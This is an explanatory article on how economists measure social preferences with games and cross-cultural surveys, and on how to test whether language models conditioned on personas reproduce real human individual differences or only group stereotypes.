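# Whose Social Preferences Language Models Default To, and Whether Conditioning Recovers Real Individual Differences

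## Social preferences, economic games and personas

Some AI agents built on large language models divide things between people, such as a bill or a refund. A simple way to test how a model makes such choices is to give it hypothetical money that it can share with a stranger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, 100 units of money and let it pass any part to an anonymous player. The model gave away 46.4% on average when the prompt did not describe the decision-maker, 49.1% when the prompt called the decision-maker generous, and 22.1% when it called the decision-maker selfish. People in the same position give about 28%, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel.

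The model came closer to the human average when told to be selfish than when given no instruction. The word "generous" made almost no difference, presumably because it was already giving nearly half.

The first question is whose preferences a model's choices resemble when the prompt doesn't describe anyone. The second is whether the model's choices when the prompt does describe someone match what such people actually do, including how they differ from one another, or only what people expect of the group.

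### Social preferences and the games that measure them

A person's social preferences are how much they weigh other people's outcomes, fairness and reciprocity, as well as their own gain, when making choices. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) distinguishes several kinds. An altruist will always give something up to make another person better off, while a spiteful person will do so to make another worse off. An inequity-averse person dislikes unequal outcomes, so they may help someone who is behind them or harm someone who is ahead. A reciprocal person responds to kindness with kindness and to hostility with hostility, even with a stranger they will never meet again.

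Economists infer these preferences from games with simple rules, played for real money. The self-interested move is easy to see, so a player who passes it up probably does so on purpose. Economists mostly use four games.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt survey, the average gift is typically between 10% and 25% of the sum, a little below Engel's figure, and choices cluster at zero and half.

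In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this would offer the smallest amount possible. In practice, proposers mostly offer 40% to 50%, and responders reject offers below 20% about half the time. Proposers offer considerably less when responders cannot reject the offer, which suggests that they are generous in the ultimatum game partly because they fear rejection.

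In the trust game, one player, the investor, sends money that the experimenter triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. If both start with 10 dollars and the investor sends 5, the receiver then holds 25. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a selfish investor who expects this sends nothing. In practice, investors send about half of what they could, and receivers return roughly the amount originally sent, so investors about break even.

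In the public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much to pay into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and splits equally. In a typical version with four players, each dollar in the pot pays every player 40 cents. The group receives $1.60, but the contributor gets back only 40 cents, so a selfish player contributes nothing. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) pooled studies with 1,042 players and found that 73% contributed nothing in the final round. This is the only one of the four games where the selfish prediction does fairly well, and it fails when players can pay to punish each other. In one experiment with punishment, about 80% of players contributed everything they had, although selfish players would never pay to punish and so the option should not have changed contributions.

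Most of these numbers come from university students in wealthy countries. Most behavioural research has studied such WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations, but they do not represent everyone. Average ultimatum offers across a set of small-scale societies, for example, ranged from 26% to 58%. How far a model is from "the human average" therefore depends on which people the average includes.

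### A formula for inequity aversion

The 1999 paper also turned inequity aversion into a formula that researchers can fit to choices. Write x for a player's own payoff and y for the other player's. The player acts to make this quantity, called utility, as large as possible:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The first term is the player's own money. The second takes away α for every dollar by which the player is behind, and the third takes away β for every dollar by which the player is ahead. A purely selfish player has α = β = 0. (In larger groups, the formula averages the penalties over all the other players.)

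Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β between 0 and 1, because a player with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to shrink their own lead, which seems implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would pay one dollar to take 1.25 dollars away from someone richer, and Fehr and Schmidt think that some people are like this.

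Take the ultimatum game first, with the total set to 1. A responder who accepts a share s below one half gets s, while the proposer keeps 1 − s. The responder is behind by 1 − 2s, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with zero and is worth zero. The responder therefore accepts when

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 / 2, or 25%. If the responder is offered 20 out of 100 dollars, accepting would leave them 60 behind, with a utility of 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, so rejecting is better. An offer of 30 gives 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, so the responder accepts. The threshold never goes above one half, however large α gets.

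The 1999 paper proposes a rough distribution of α, chosen to match what responders do in ultimatum experiments:

| α | Assumed share of people | Smallest share they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | anything positive |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% |

Only β matters for the dictator's choice. A dictator who gives away s keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s. Utility is (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s), which rearranges to (1 − β) + s(2β − 1). If β is above 0.5, utility rises with every cent given, up to an equal split. If β is below 0.5, utility falls with every cent given, so the dictator gives nothing. The threshold is 0.5 because giving a dollar costs one dollar but narrows the gap by two. Giving more than half always lowers utility, since the dictator loses money and falls behind.

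This all-or-nothing prediction is wrong, as Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge. In one well-known experiment, about 60% of dictators gave more than nothing but less than half. The suggested fix is to let the penalty for being ahead grow faster as the lead gets larger, which makes in-between gifts possible. The formula also leaves out intentions and players who simply want the total payoff to be as large as possible.

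Still, the calculation shows why an average can mislead. The paper assumes that 40% of people have a β above 0.5. Under the simple formula, those people give half and everyone else gives nothing, so the average gift is 20%, an amount nobody in this population gives. Similarly, a model's average of 22.1% could come from giving about 22% every time, or from giving half in 44% of runs and nothing in the rest. Only the full distribution of answers can distinguish the two.

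### Where a model's answers come from

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In the second stage, people rate the model's answers, and developers train a separate model to predict those ratings, then adjust the original model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, point out that the pretraining text contains evidence about human behaviour both in everyday writing, where people haggle, share and complain about prices, and in social science, including papers on the games described above. Neither source is a representative sample of humanity, because people choose what to write down, journals choose what to publish, and companies choose which text to keep for training.

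When the prompt names no person, country or character to represent, the model's answers show its default. This default is a spread of answers, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. It can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran eight models from different companies through the dictator game and found that most of them centred on an equal split. Replacing one short system prompt with another, such as "You are an assistant", mostly changed little, but longer ones taken from commercial chatbots made several of the models more generous. Models may split evenly because fairness is a safe answer, but Einwiller and colleagues say that the possible causes are hard to separate.

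Persona conditioning means adding a description of a person or group to the prompt, without changing the model itself, so that the model answers as that person or group would. Describing the person as "selfish" more or less tells the model to give less, so giving less shows that the model can follow an instruction. "A retired teacher from Lima" contains no such hint, so to answer accurately the model needs to have learned something true about how retired teachers in Lima share money and how much they differ among themselves.

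A "preference" here means a regularity in a model's choices and implies nothing about feelings, even though the usual descriptions of α and β use words like "dislike". Even for people, the motive behind a choice is debatable. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, explain dictators' gifts by the discomfort of breaking a norm of equal splitting. This differs from disliking inequality, although both lead to giving.

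The regularity can extend beyond one game. Zhang and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity that differed between the generous and selfish prompts, then strengthened or reversed those patterns in prompts with no persona. In the trust game, the share the model invested rose from 16.4% to 43.2% in one direction and fell to 2.8% in the other, while its answers to arithmetic puzzles barely changed. So something inside this model affects how it treats other players across different games. Without these changes, the model gives away nearly half its money as a dictator but invests only a sixth of it in the trust game, where people invest about half, so a generous default in one game is a poor guide to behavior in another.

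### The first simulated players

Researchers have used personas to stand in for experimental subjects since the GPT-3 era. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, first posted in 2022, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) simulated responders in a 10-dollar ultimatum game. They gave each persona only a title and a surname, combining "Mr." or "Ms." with 500 surnames from US census data, 100 from each of five racial groups, and formed 10,000 pairs of proposer and responder. For each pair and each offer from 0 to 10 dollars, they measured how likely the model was to continue the story with "accept" or "reject".

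The largest of the five models tested in this game produced an acceptance curve much like the human one. Its responders nearly always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted 1 dollar or less. The smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer. The names also had a consistent effect, since a pair that was more willing than average to settle at 2 dollars was also more willing at 3.

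That consistency does not show that the simulations were accurate, since there was no real Ms. Huang to compare with the simulated one. Simulated men accepted 2 dollars from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted 2 dollars from a man only 20% of the time, and the two groups hardly overlapped. Human studies of gender in this game have produced conflicting results, so such a wide gap looks more like a stereotype than a finding. The models may also have been recalling published results. Aher and colleagues thought the models had almost certainly seen descriptions of these classic experiments, so they wrote new versions of three of their four studies, but they left the ultimatum game in its original form.

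John Horton's 2023 draft on "Homo silicus" proposed using language models the way economists use *Homo economicus*, the rational and usually selfish person of economic theory. The researcher gives the model preferences, puts it in a situation and sees what it does. Horton told the models to care only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about their own payoff. The draft's GPT-3 results are now of historical interest, and the paper's 2026 revision calls those models "woefully out-of-date".

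The revision repeats the exercise with models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the prompt included a motive, the models nearly always chose accordingly. Without one, they differed from the human subjects and from each other, with one model leaning selfish and three leaning towards the largest total payoff. Horton and colleagues then searched for the mix of personas that best matched the human choices overall. For every model, the best mix was a little over half selfish agents, with most or all of the rest caring about the total. On a new set of games, these mixes had about half the squared error of the same models with no persona (0.094 against 0.182). This improves predictions of group behaviour, but the researchers set the proportions using the group's earlier choices, and the method doesn't identify which individuals are selfish.

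## Choosing the human data: how people in different societies play

To check whether a model can answer as a Kenyan herder or a Swiss pensioner would, a tester needs to know how those people answer. Researchers have collected a lot of this data since the late 1990s, but no single dataset suits every purpose. Some teams paid a few dozen people in each place to play real games, while others asked about a thousand people per country a handful of survey questions.

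### Games in small-scale societies

For years, ultimatum game results from university students in different countries looked much the same. In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who clear and farm small plots in the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers offered 26% of the money on average. Responders rejected one of 21 offers, although over three quarters of the offers were below 30%.

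To find out whether this was a fluke, twelve field researchers gathered results from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported that average ultimatum offers were lowest among the Machiguenga and highest, at 58%, in Lamalera, a whale-hunting community in Indonesia. Offers in industrialized societies typically average about 44%.

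No society played as pure self-interest predicts, but they departed from it in different ways. Hadza foragers in Tanzania made low offers and often rejected them. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, though nearly half were 30% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above half about as often as unfairly low ones. Henrich and his co-authors link this to local gift-giving, where accepting a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in at any time.

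*'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*, a longer account of the same project by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, also describes public goods games. The Tsimane contributed 54% on average, which is within the usual range for students. But most students contribute everything or nothing, which hardly any Tsimane did.

To explain the differences between societies, the researchers ranked them on how much people rely on cooperation beyond the family and on how much they buy and sell in markets. The field researchers made each ranking by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until nobody needed to move. Societies that ranked higher on either measure made higher offers. The two rankings explained 68% of the variation in average offers in the 2001 paper, and 47% in the longer account, which used a broader index of market integration. Sex, age, education and relative wealth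 did not predict individual offers across the sample once the analysis allowed for group differences. The rankings are subjective, though, and the data cannot show whether markets make people share or sharing helps markets grow.

These data also have practical weaknesses. Samples ranged from 10 to 117 pairs per group, and procedures varied. Players in Lamalera divided cigarettes instead of cash, and the researcher working with the Aché of Paraguay explained the game by comparing it to sharing meat. The differences in procedure probably don't explain the main pattern, because Henrich used the same procedure with three groups and got average offers of 26% from the Machiguenga, 34% from Mapuche farmers in Chile and 48% from students in Los Angeles.

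Even the published figures changed between the two accounts. The average Aché offer went from 51% to 48%, and rejections among the Quichua of Ecuador went from two in 13 to none in 14. Anyone who scores a model against these figures should say which version they used.

### Punishment, markets and religion

A second round of fieldwork was more uniform. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) ran games with 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including city workers in Ghana and students and other adults in the United States. The stake was always one day's local wage, and everyone had to answer test questions correctly before playing. Responders stated in advance whether they would accept each possible offer from 0% to 100%. This procedure, called the strategy method, shows how people would react even to offers that nobody makes.

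In every population, responders rejected offers more often as the offers fell from half towards zero. Overall, 56.5% of responders rejected an offer of 10%, but the share was below 15% in five populations and above 60% in four others. In six of the 14 non-student populations, rejections also rose as offers went above half, so the pattern from New Guinea was fairly common.

The researchers added a third-party punishment game. Suppose the first player divides 100 dollars with a second player, who has no say. A third player, who has 50 dollars, can spend 10 dollars to take 30 away from the first player. Overall, two thirds of the people in the third role would pay to punish someone who gave nothing. The share was about 28% among the Tsimane and the Hadza, and over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.

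Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, used this second round to retest the market explanation with a better measure, the percentage of a household's calories that it buys. This percentage runs from zero among the Hadza to 100 in Accra and rural Missouri. Population averages on this measure account for 52% of the variation in average dictator gifts, which ranged from 26% to 47% of the stake. Christians and Muslims also gave more than people who followed a local religion or none in the ultimatum game, and probably in the dictator game too. Larger communities punished more. The two New Guinea populations don't fit the market explanation well, since they give a lot and buy little of their food.

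Punishment varies among students too. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the public goods game in groups of four. Each player started every round with 20 tokens and, after seeing what the others had contributed, could spend one token to take three from another player. In every city some players punished those who contributed little. In cities such as Muscat and Athens, many also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which is called antisocial punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. The textbook result that punishment makes nearly everyone contribute therefore holds only in some places, even among students of similar age and background, and a model that had learned only that result would predict play in Athens poorly.

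### Averages over published experiments

A tester who only wants a human average can use a meta-analysis such as Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), which pooled 75 ultimatum game results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Rejection rates differed between world regions, but offers did not.

Engel's meta-analysis of dictator games, the source of the 28% average, also gives the distribution. About 36% of dictators give nothing, 17% give exactly half and 5% give everything. These figures are useful for checking whether a model's default distribution resembles the human one, but less useful as a description of humanity, since most of the players were students and each country's weight depends on how many experiments economists ran there.

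### Survey questions in 76 countries

The largest dataset is the Global Preference Survey. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 80,000 people by adding a short set of questions to the 2012 Gallup World Poll. The survey covered 76 countries that together hold about 90% of the world's population, with a typical national sample of 1,000 people, drawn to be representative.

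Nobody in this survey played a game. Respondents answered hypothetical questions and rated themselves from 0 to 10. Four of the six measures concern other people:

- For altruism, respondents said how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate to a good cause, and how willing they are to give without expecting anything in return.
- For positive reciprocity, they imagined that a stranger had gone out of their way to help them when they were lost, and said which thank-you gift, if any, they would give. They also rated their willingness to return favours.
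- For negative reciprocity, they rated their willingness to take revenge, to punish people who treat them unfairly, and to punish people who treat others unfairly.
- For trust, they rated how far they assume that people have only the best intentions.

The other two measures are patience and willingness to take risks. Interviewers used local currency and scaled the amounts to each country's median income.

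The connection to games comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Falk and colleagues explain in an appendix that 409 German undergraduates made choices for real money in laboratory experiments, then answered a long list of possible survey questions. The team kept the questions that best predicted the paid choices. This is an advantage over using questions that merely sound relevant. For example, across 35 countries, average answers to a World Values Survey question about whether doing something for the good of society is important to a person correlate at only 0.20 with the altruism measure.

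However, the validation covered students in one country, and a question that predicts giving in Germany might not predict it in Malawi. Somewhat reassuringly, people with higher scores also report more donating, volunteering and helping in most of the countries. Self-ratings are harder to compare across countries, because people in one place may avoid the ends of a scale that people elsewhere use freely. For this reason, Falk and colleagues compare self-rated maths skills only within countries, and the same worry applies to self-rated willingness to punish.

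The sample for the United Arab Emirates leaves out non-Arabs, who are more than half of the adult population. The article and its appendix also give different weights for combining the two altruism questions. In the article, the donation question has a weight of 0.635 and the self-rating 0.365; the appendix reverses these. Anyone who computes altruism scores for a model should check which weights reproduce the published human scores.

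The results don't divide neatly between WEIRD countries and the rest. On altruism, the United States, Canada and Australia as a group are 0.26 standard deviations above the world average, and South and East Asia is 0.13 above. Western Europe is 0.04 below the average, and Eastern Europe is 0.22 below.

A later Gallup study, *Fairness Across the World* by Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden, used real money, though not the respondents' own. About 65,000 people in 60 countries decided whether to redistribute earnings between two workers they would never meet, after either luck or performance had determined who got the money. People mostly accepted more inequality when it reflected performance. The task measures what people think is fair when none of their own money is at stake, so it is a good match for a model that divides money between two users but a poor match for the dictator game.

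| Data | People | Task | Decider's own money at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henrich and colleagues, first round | 15 small-scale societies | Mainly ultimatum, some dictator and public goods | Yes |
| Henrich and colleagues, second round | 15 mixed populations | Dictator, ultimatum, third-party punishment | Yes |
| Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter | Students in 16 cities | Public goods with punishment | Yes |
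| Oosterbeek and colleagues; Engel | Mostly students | Ultimatum; dictator | Usually |
| Falk and colleagues | National samples, 76 countries | Survey questions | No |
| Almås and colleagues | National samples, 60 countries | Dividing money between two others | No |

### Most of the variation is within countries

The Global Preference Survey has large samples from many countries, so it can show how much of the variation between people comes from differences between countries, which is roughly a tenth. The first column of numbers in the table below comes from Falk and colleagues. The next two columns give the between-society and within-society spreads calculated from it, in units where the standard deviation across all individuals is 1.

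| Measure | Share of variation between countries | Between-society spread | Within-society spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 12.3% | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Trust | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Patience | 13.5% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 0.30 | 0.95 |

(The spreads are the square roots of the two shares. For altruism, √0.123 is 0.35 and √0.877 is 0.94.)

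Countries still differ. For altruism, 80% of pairs of countries differ by a statistically significant amount, but with a thousand people in each country, even a modest difference is significant. Consider a country whose average altruism is one between-society spread above the world average. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from that country is more altruistic than a random person from an average country about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the two countries had the same average.

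This limits what a persona based on nationality can do. A model that predicted each person's altruism as their country's exact average would have an individual-level correlation of about 0.35 across the world sample. That could look like a decent result, but its predictions would be the same for everyone in a country.

Adding basic demographics to country hardly helps predict a person's preferences. Falk and colleagues found that country, age, gender and self-rated maths skills together explained 13% of the variation in altruism and 11% in negative reciprocity and trust. Women scored a tenth of a standard deviation higher than men on altruism, a small difference compared with the variation among women. Other facts about a person might predict more, and the calculation assumes that age and gender relate to preferences in the same way everywhere, which isn't quite true. Still, if a language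 model gives very different answers for men and women, or for old and young people, it probably overstates the real differences.

Differences between groups can account for a larger share of the variation in games than in surveys. In the first round of studies in small-scale societies, group membership explained about 12% of the variation in ultimatum offers, close to the survey figures. In the second round, Henrich and colleagues found that differences between populations accounted for 34.4% of the variation in the lowest offer people would accept and 38.2% in the equivalent measure for third-party punishment. Those populations were unusually diverse by design, and each was small and local, while a country contains many communities whose differences a national average can hide. Responding to an unfair offer may also depend more on local custom than making an offer does. The right share depends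 on the task and on which groups a tester compares, and even in these games most of the variation was within populations.

### Do people repeat their choices?

Some of the apparent variation within a country is noise, because people answer the same question somewhat differently when asked again. Falk and colleagues report that correlations between first and second answers are typically 0.5 to 0.6 for single questions like theirs.

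If each answer is a stable preference plus random noise, the retest correlation is the share of the variation that is stable. Noise mostly cancels out in a country's average, so it inflates mainly the variation within countries. Dividing the between-country share by the retest correlation corrects for this. At a retest correlation of 0.6, the between-country share rises from 12.3% to about 21% for altruism and from 7% to about 12% for negative reciprocity. Even at 0.33, which Falk and colleagues consider very conservative, the share for altruism is 37%. Within-country variation is still larger in every case.

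The same assumption sets a retest ceiling, the highest correlation a model's predictions can be expected to reach with people's answers. If 60% of the variation in answers is stable, perfect predictions of everyone's stable preference would correlate with their actual answers at √0.6, or about 0.77. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore about 65% of the maximum.

These retest figures come from survey questions, and some of the best evidence concerns risk, not sharing. A single choice in a game could be noisier than a survey answer, but there is some evidence that behavior in games is stable too. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found that people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and to cooperate again when they played later. Group averages are also fairly stable. When researchers returned to the Au, the Hadza and the Tsimane in the second round of fieldwork with a different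 version of the ultimatum game, they largely reproduced the unusual results from the first round.

Some choices predict each other better than others do. Within countries, the survey measures of altruism and positive reciprocity correlate at 0.33, and altruism and trust at 0.15. Positive and negative reciprocity correlate at 0.01, so whether someone returns favours barely predicts whether they take revenge. Peysakhovich and colleagues similarly found that cooperative people were no more willing than others to punish. A test that checks only generosity, or averages everything into a single "prosociality" score, will miss much of what makes people different.

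Whether more generous societies punish more depends on the dataset. In the second round of fieldwork, populations that were more willing to punish on behalf of others also gave more in the dictator game. In the Global Preference Survey, countries that score higher on negative reciprocity are no more altruistic. The results may differ because the survey measure combines revenge with defending others, and only one of its three questions is about defending others.

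### What do the games measure?

A dictator's gift may reflect a wish to follow norms instead of altruism, as Niszczota and Antoniou suggest. They express this idea with a formula from earlier work. Applied to a dictator who divides a total of 1 and gives away s, where the norm is an equal split, it says that the dictator maximizes

U = (1 − s) − γ(½ − s)²

Here γ is how much the person cares about following the norm. If γ is 1 or less, the best choice is to give nothing. Above that, the best gift is ½ − 1/(2γ), so a person with γ = 2 gives a quarter. Unlike the simple formula for inequity aversion, this one allows gifts between zero and half.

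But a dictator who gives s is ahead by 1 − 2s, which is twice the distance from the norm. A person who dislikes being ahead, with a penalty that grows with the square of the lead, would therefore make the same choices, so more data from this game could not distinguish the two people. They would behave differently if the norm changed, for example because the dictator had earned the money and no longer felt that the other player deserved half.

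The cross-cultural researchers mostly favour an explanation based on norms. In the 2001 paper, Henrich and his co-authors suggest that players ask themselves what familiar situation the game resembles. Orma herders in Kenya quickly named the public goods game after *harambee*, a custom of village collections for schools and roads, and contributed generously. In 2010, Henrich and colleagues argued that cash and anonymity lead people to apply their local norms for dealing with strangers. If so, we can learn little from the games about how the same people treat relatives or neighbours. The Psychologist reported that the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby was also wary of drawing strong conclusions from anonymous games, because people in ancestral societies lived in small groups where everybody knew each other. His objection is to conclusions about how human nature evolved, so it applies less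 to using the games as a yardstick for models.

Testing a model does not require settling this debate, because the test measures whether the model predicts what people do in a given situation. The debate matters when someone generalizes from the result. A model that correctly predicts how Orma herders play an anonymous cash game may not predict how they would divide an inheritance.

### Matching the model's task to the data

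The simplest rule for a tester is to give the model the same task the people had. If responders stated in advance which offers they would accept, the model should too, since Oosterbeek and colleagues found more rejections with that method. If people rated themselves from 0 to 10, the model should do the same, because its gift in a dictator game isn't comparable to their ratings.

A model's choices are necessarily hypothetical, while people in these experiments play for real money. According to Henrich and colleagues, multiplying the stake by up to 25 changes people's ultimatum offers by only 1% to 2%, but that doesn't prove that people behave the same way with imaginary money. The Global Preference Survey avoids this mismatch because its respondents also answered hypothetically, but its link to real choices depends on the German validation study.

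Whether to use student or national samples depends on the claim being tested. Student data can test whether a model simulates students but cannot show that it represents a country, especially since Henrich and colleagues note that behaviour in these games keeps changing until people reach their mid-twenties. National samples, however, contain few people from small or remote communities like those in the field studies.

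Misunderstandings and translation can create false differences in both human and model data. Before the Global Preference Survey began, Gallup tried the questions on 10 to 15 people in each of 22 countries. The word "charity" confused people in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, so Gallup changed it to "good cause". "Lottery" troubled some Muslim respondents, so it became "draw". A tester who writes new translations for a model may undo such fixes. The field researchers also checked that their players understood the payoffs, and it makes sense to do the same with a model before treating an odd answer as a preference.

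The data are also getting old. The first field games date from the 1990s and the Global Preference Survey from 2012. If a 2026 model's choices differ from these data, the model may be wrong, or people may have changed.

The opposite problem, a model that matches the human data because it has memorized them, is harder to detect. The averages for the small-scale societies have been in widely read papers for two decades, and the individual answers to the Global Preference Survey are free to download. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) simulated six small-scale societies, five of which already had published ultimatum game results. The sixth, the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil, had none to check the simulation against.

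A tester can ask the model directly for the published figures, or change the amounts and the story to see whether it is still accurate. It is safer to use data collected after the model was trained. For example, Niszczota and Antoniou ran their first study in September 2025, with a representative sample of about 1,150 people in the United Kingdom, so the answers cannot be in the training data of a model trained before then. Participants rated how appropriate each possible split was but did not divide any money, so the study can test whether a model identifies a norm correctly, but not whether it predicts how often people follow it.

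## Choosing the tests: real individual differences or stereotypes

Suppose a tester has a thousand Peruvians' answers to a question about sharing money, and asks a model to answer as each person, given a short description of that person. The model recovers real individual differences if the people it portrays as generous are more generous than the other Peruvians, and if its answers vary about as much as the real answers.

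A model can appear to recover individual differences when it has not. It might match the Peruvian average while giving the same answer for every Peruvian. It might also exaggerate a real difference between groups, making nearly every woman generous and nearly every man selfish. A model that treats members of a group as identical is stereotyping, even if its expectation about the group is accurate. In other cases, a model's answers might vary as much as people's do but have no connection to the person in the prompt. No single measure distinguishes all these cases, so a tester needs several.

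### Comparing societies

The simplest test is of level, or whether the model's answers are too high or too low overall:

level error = (model average − human average) / human standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation makes questions with different scales comparable. But a model could be too generous by the same amount everywhere and still be right about how societies differ, which takes two more tests. The compression ratio shows whether the differences are the right size:

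compression ratio = standard deviation of the model's society averages / standard deviation of the human society averages

Each society's human average comes from a sample, so some of the spread between averages is sampling error. With n people per society, sampling error adds roughly the within-society variance divided by n to the variance between societies. This hardly matters with a thousand people per country. With 30 people per society, and spreads like those in the Global Preference Survey, sampling error would make up about a fifth of the observed variance between societies, and ignoring it would overstate how much the model compresses their differences. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) corrects for sampling error and still finds that the spread between societies in four models is only 47% to 54% of the human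 spread.

Pattern correlation is the correlation across societies between the model's averages and the human ones. It shows whether the model ranks societies correctly, but it doesn't measure compression or errors in overall level. A model that halved every society's distance from the world average would have a compression ratio of 0.5 and a perfect pattern correlation. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), simulated populations were healthier than the real ones, yet their county-level health figures correlated with the real figures at about 0.75. Pattern correlations also need many societies. With only 15, as in each round of the small-scale fieldwork, even a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance.

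### Comparing people within a society

The within-society spread is the standard deviation of individuals around their own society's average. Together with the between-society spread, it gives the share of variance that the label explains:

share = between² / (between² + within²)

If a label explains a much larger share of the variation in the model's answers than in people's, the model relies too much on that label. The same formula works for labels other than country. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in US survey data, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

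That paper presents its result as the opposite of the common worry that models wash out differences between groups, but both can happen at once. In an invented example, people have a between-society spread of 0.35 and a within-society spread of 0.94, close to the real figures for altruism. Country then explains 0.35² / (0.35² + 0.94²), or 12%, of the variance. A model has a between-society spread of 0.17 and a within-society spread of 0.14. Its compression ratio is 0.17 / 0.35, or 0.49, so it makes countries look about half as different as they are. But country explains 0.17² / (0.17² + 0.14²), or 60%, of the variance in its answers. The answers still depend mostly on country, as a stereotype would, because the model shrinks differences within countries even more than differences between them.

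### Matching answers to particular people

All of these numbers would stay the same if someone shuffled the model's answers among the thousand Peruvians. The individual-level correlation would change, because for each question it compares the model's answers for particular people with those people's own answers. Calculating it within each country as well as across the whole sample is useful, since country averages alone can produce a correlation of about 0.35 across the world.

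Some similar-sounding measures are much easier to score well on. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested models that had each received one person's answers to over 500 earlier questions. They point out that a previous study had correlated answers across questions for each person, instead of across people for each question. A model can score well on the per-person correlation just by knowing which statements most people agree with.

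In the tests by Peng and colleagues, random answers scored 0.63 on a common accuracy measure, one minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. The measure can also miss real progress. In their example, two people rate themselves 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is a model that predicts 3 and 5. Both get the same accuracy, although only the second correctly predicts which person's rating is higher.

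The retest ceiling puts the correlation in context. If the ceiling is 0.77, a model with a correlation of 0.30 has reached 39% of it. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested 1,052 American adults twice, two weeks apart, to measure the ceiling directly. For some comparisons they also corrected for randomness in the model, using a formula from the psychologist Charles Spearman:

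corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(human retest correlation × model rerun correlation)

This estimates how well the model's stable answers match people's stable answers. It is useful for diagnosis but overstates the match for a model that will answer only once in practice.

### How much can the facts in a persona predict?

A correlation may be low because the persona contains too little information. If a description gives only someone's age, sex and country, no method can extract much from it. A tester can estimate how much information it contains by fitting an ordinary regression to the same facts and checking the predictions on people whose answers were not used in the fit.

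The share of variance that the regression explains, R², also sets a limit. Write each person's answer y as the best linear prediction from the facts, ŷ, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with all of them. Any other linear prediction p from the same facts is uncorrelated with the remainder too, so p can correlate with y only through ŷ:

corr(p, y) = corr(p, ŷ) × SD(ŷ) / SD(y) ≤ SD(ŷ) / SD(y) = √R²

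If the facts explain 17% of human variance, a linear predictor that uses them can reach a correlation of at most √0.17, or about 0.41, which is just over half of a retest ceiling of 0.77.

Language models aren't linear, so they could in principle exceed this limit by combining facts in ways the regression misses, such as an effect of age that reverses between countries. Their limit has the same form, with ŷ replaced by the average answer of everyone who shares exactly the same facts. Even a better model can't exceed that limit unless it is given a more detailed description of each person.

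*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) recommends running a regression before any simulation, to see how much of the variance in people's answers is explained by facts about them. In most of the paper's ten datasets, people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness or offensiveness, and facts about the rater explained 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance. Persona prompts brought only small gains on these datasets. For the 2012 US presidential vote, facts about the voter, including their attitudes, explained 72%. On a wider set of survey questions, the best language model captured 81% of the variance that a regression could explain.

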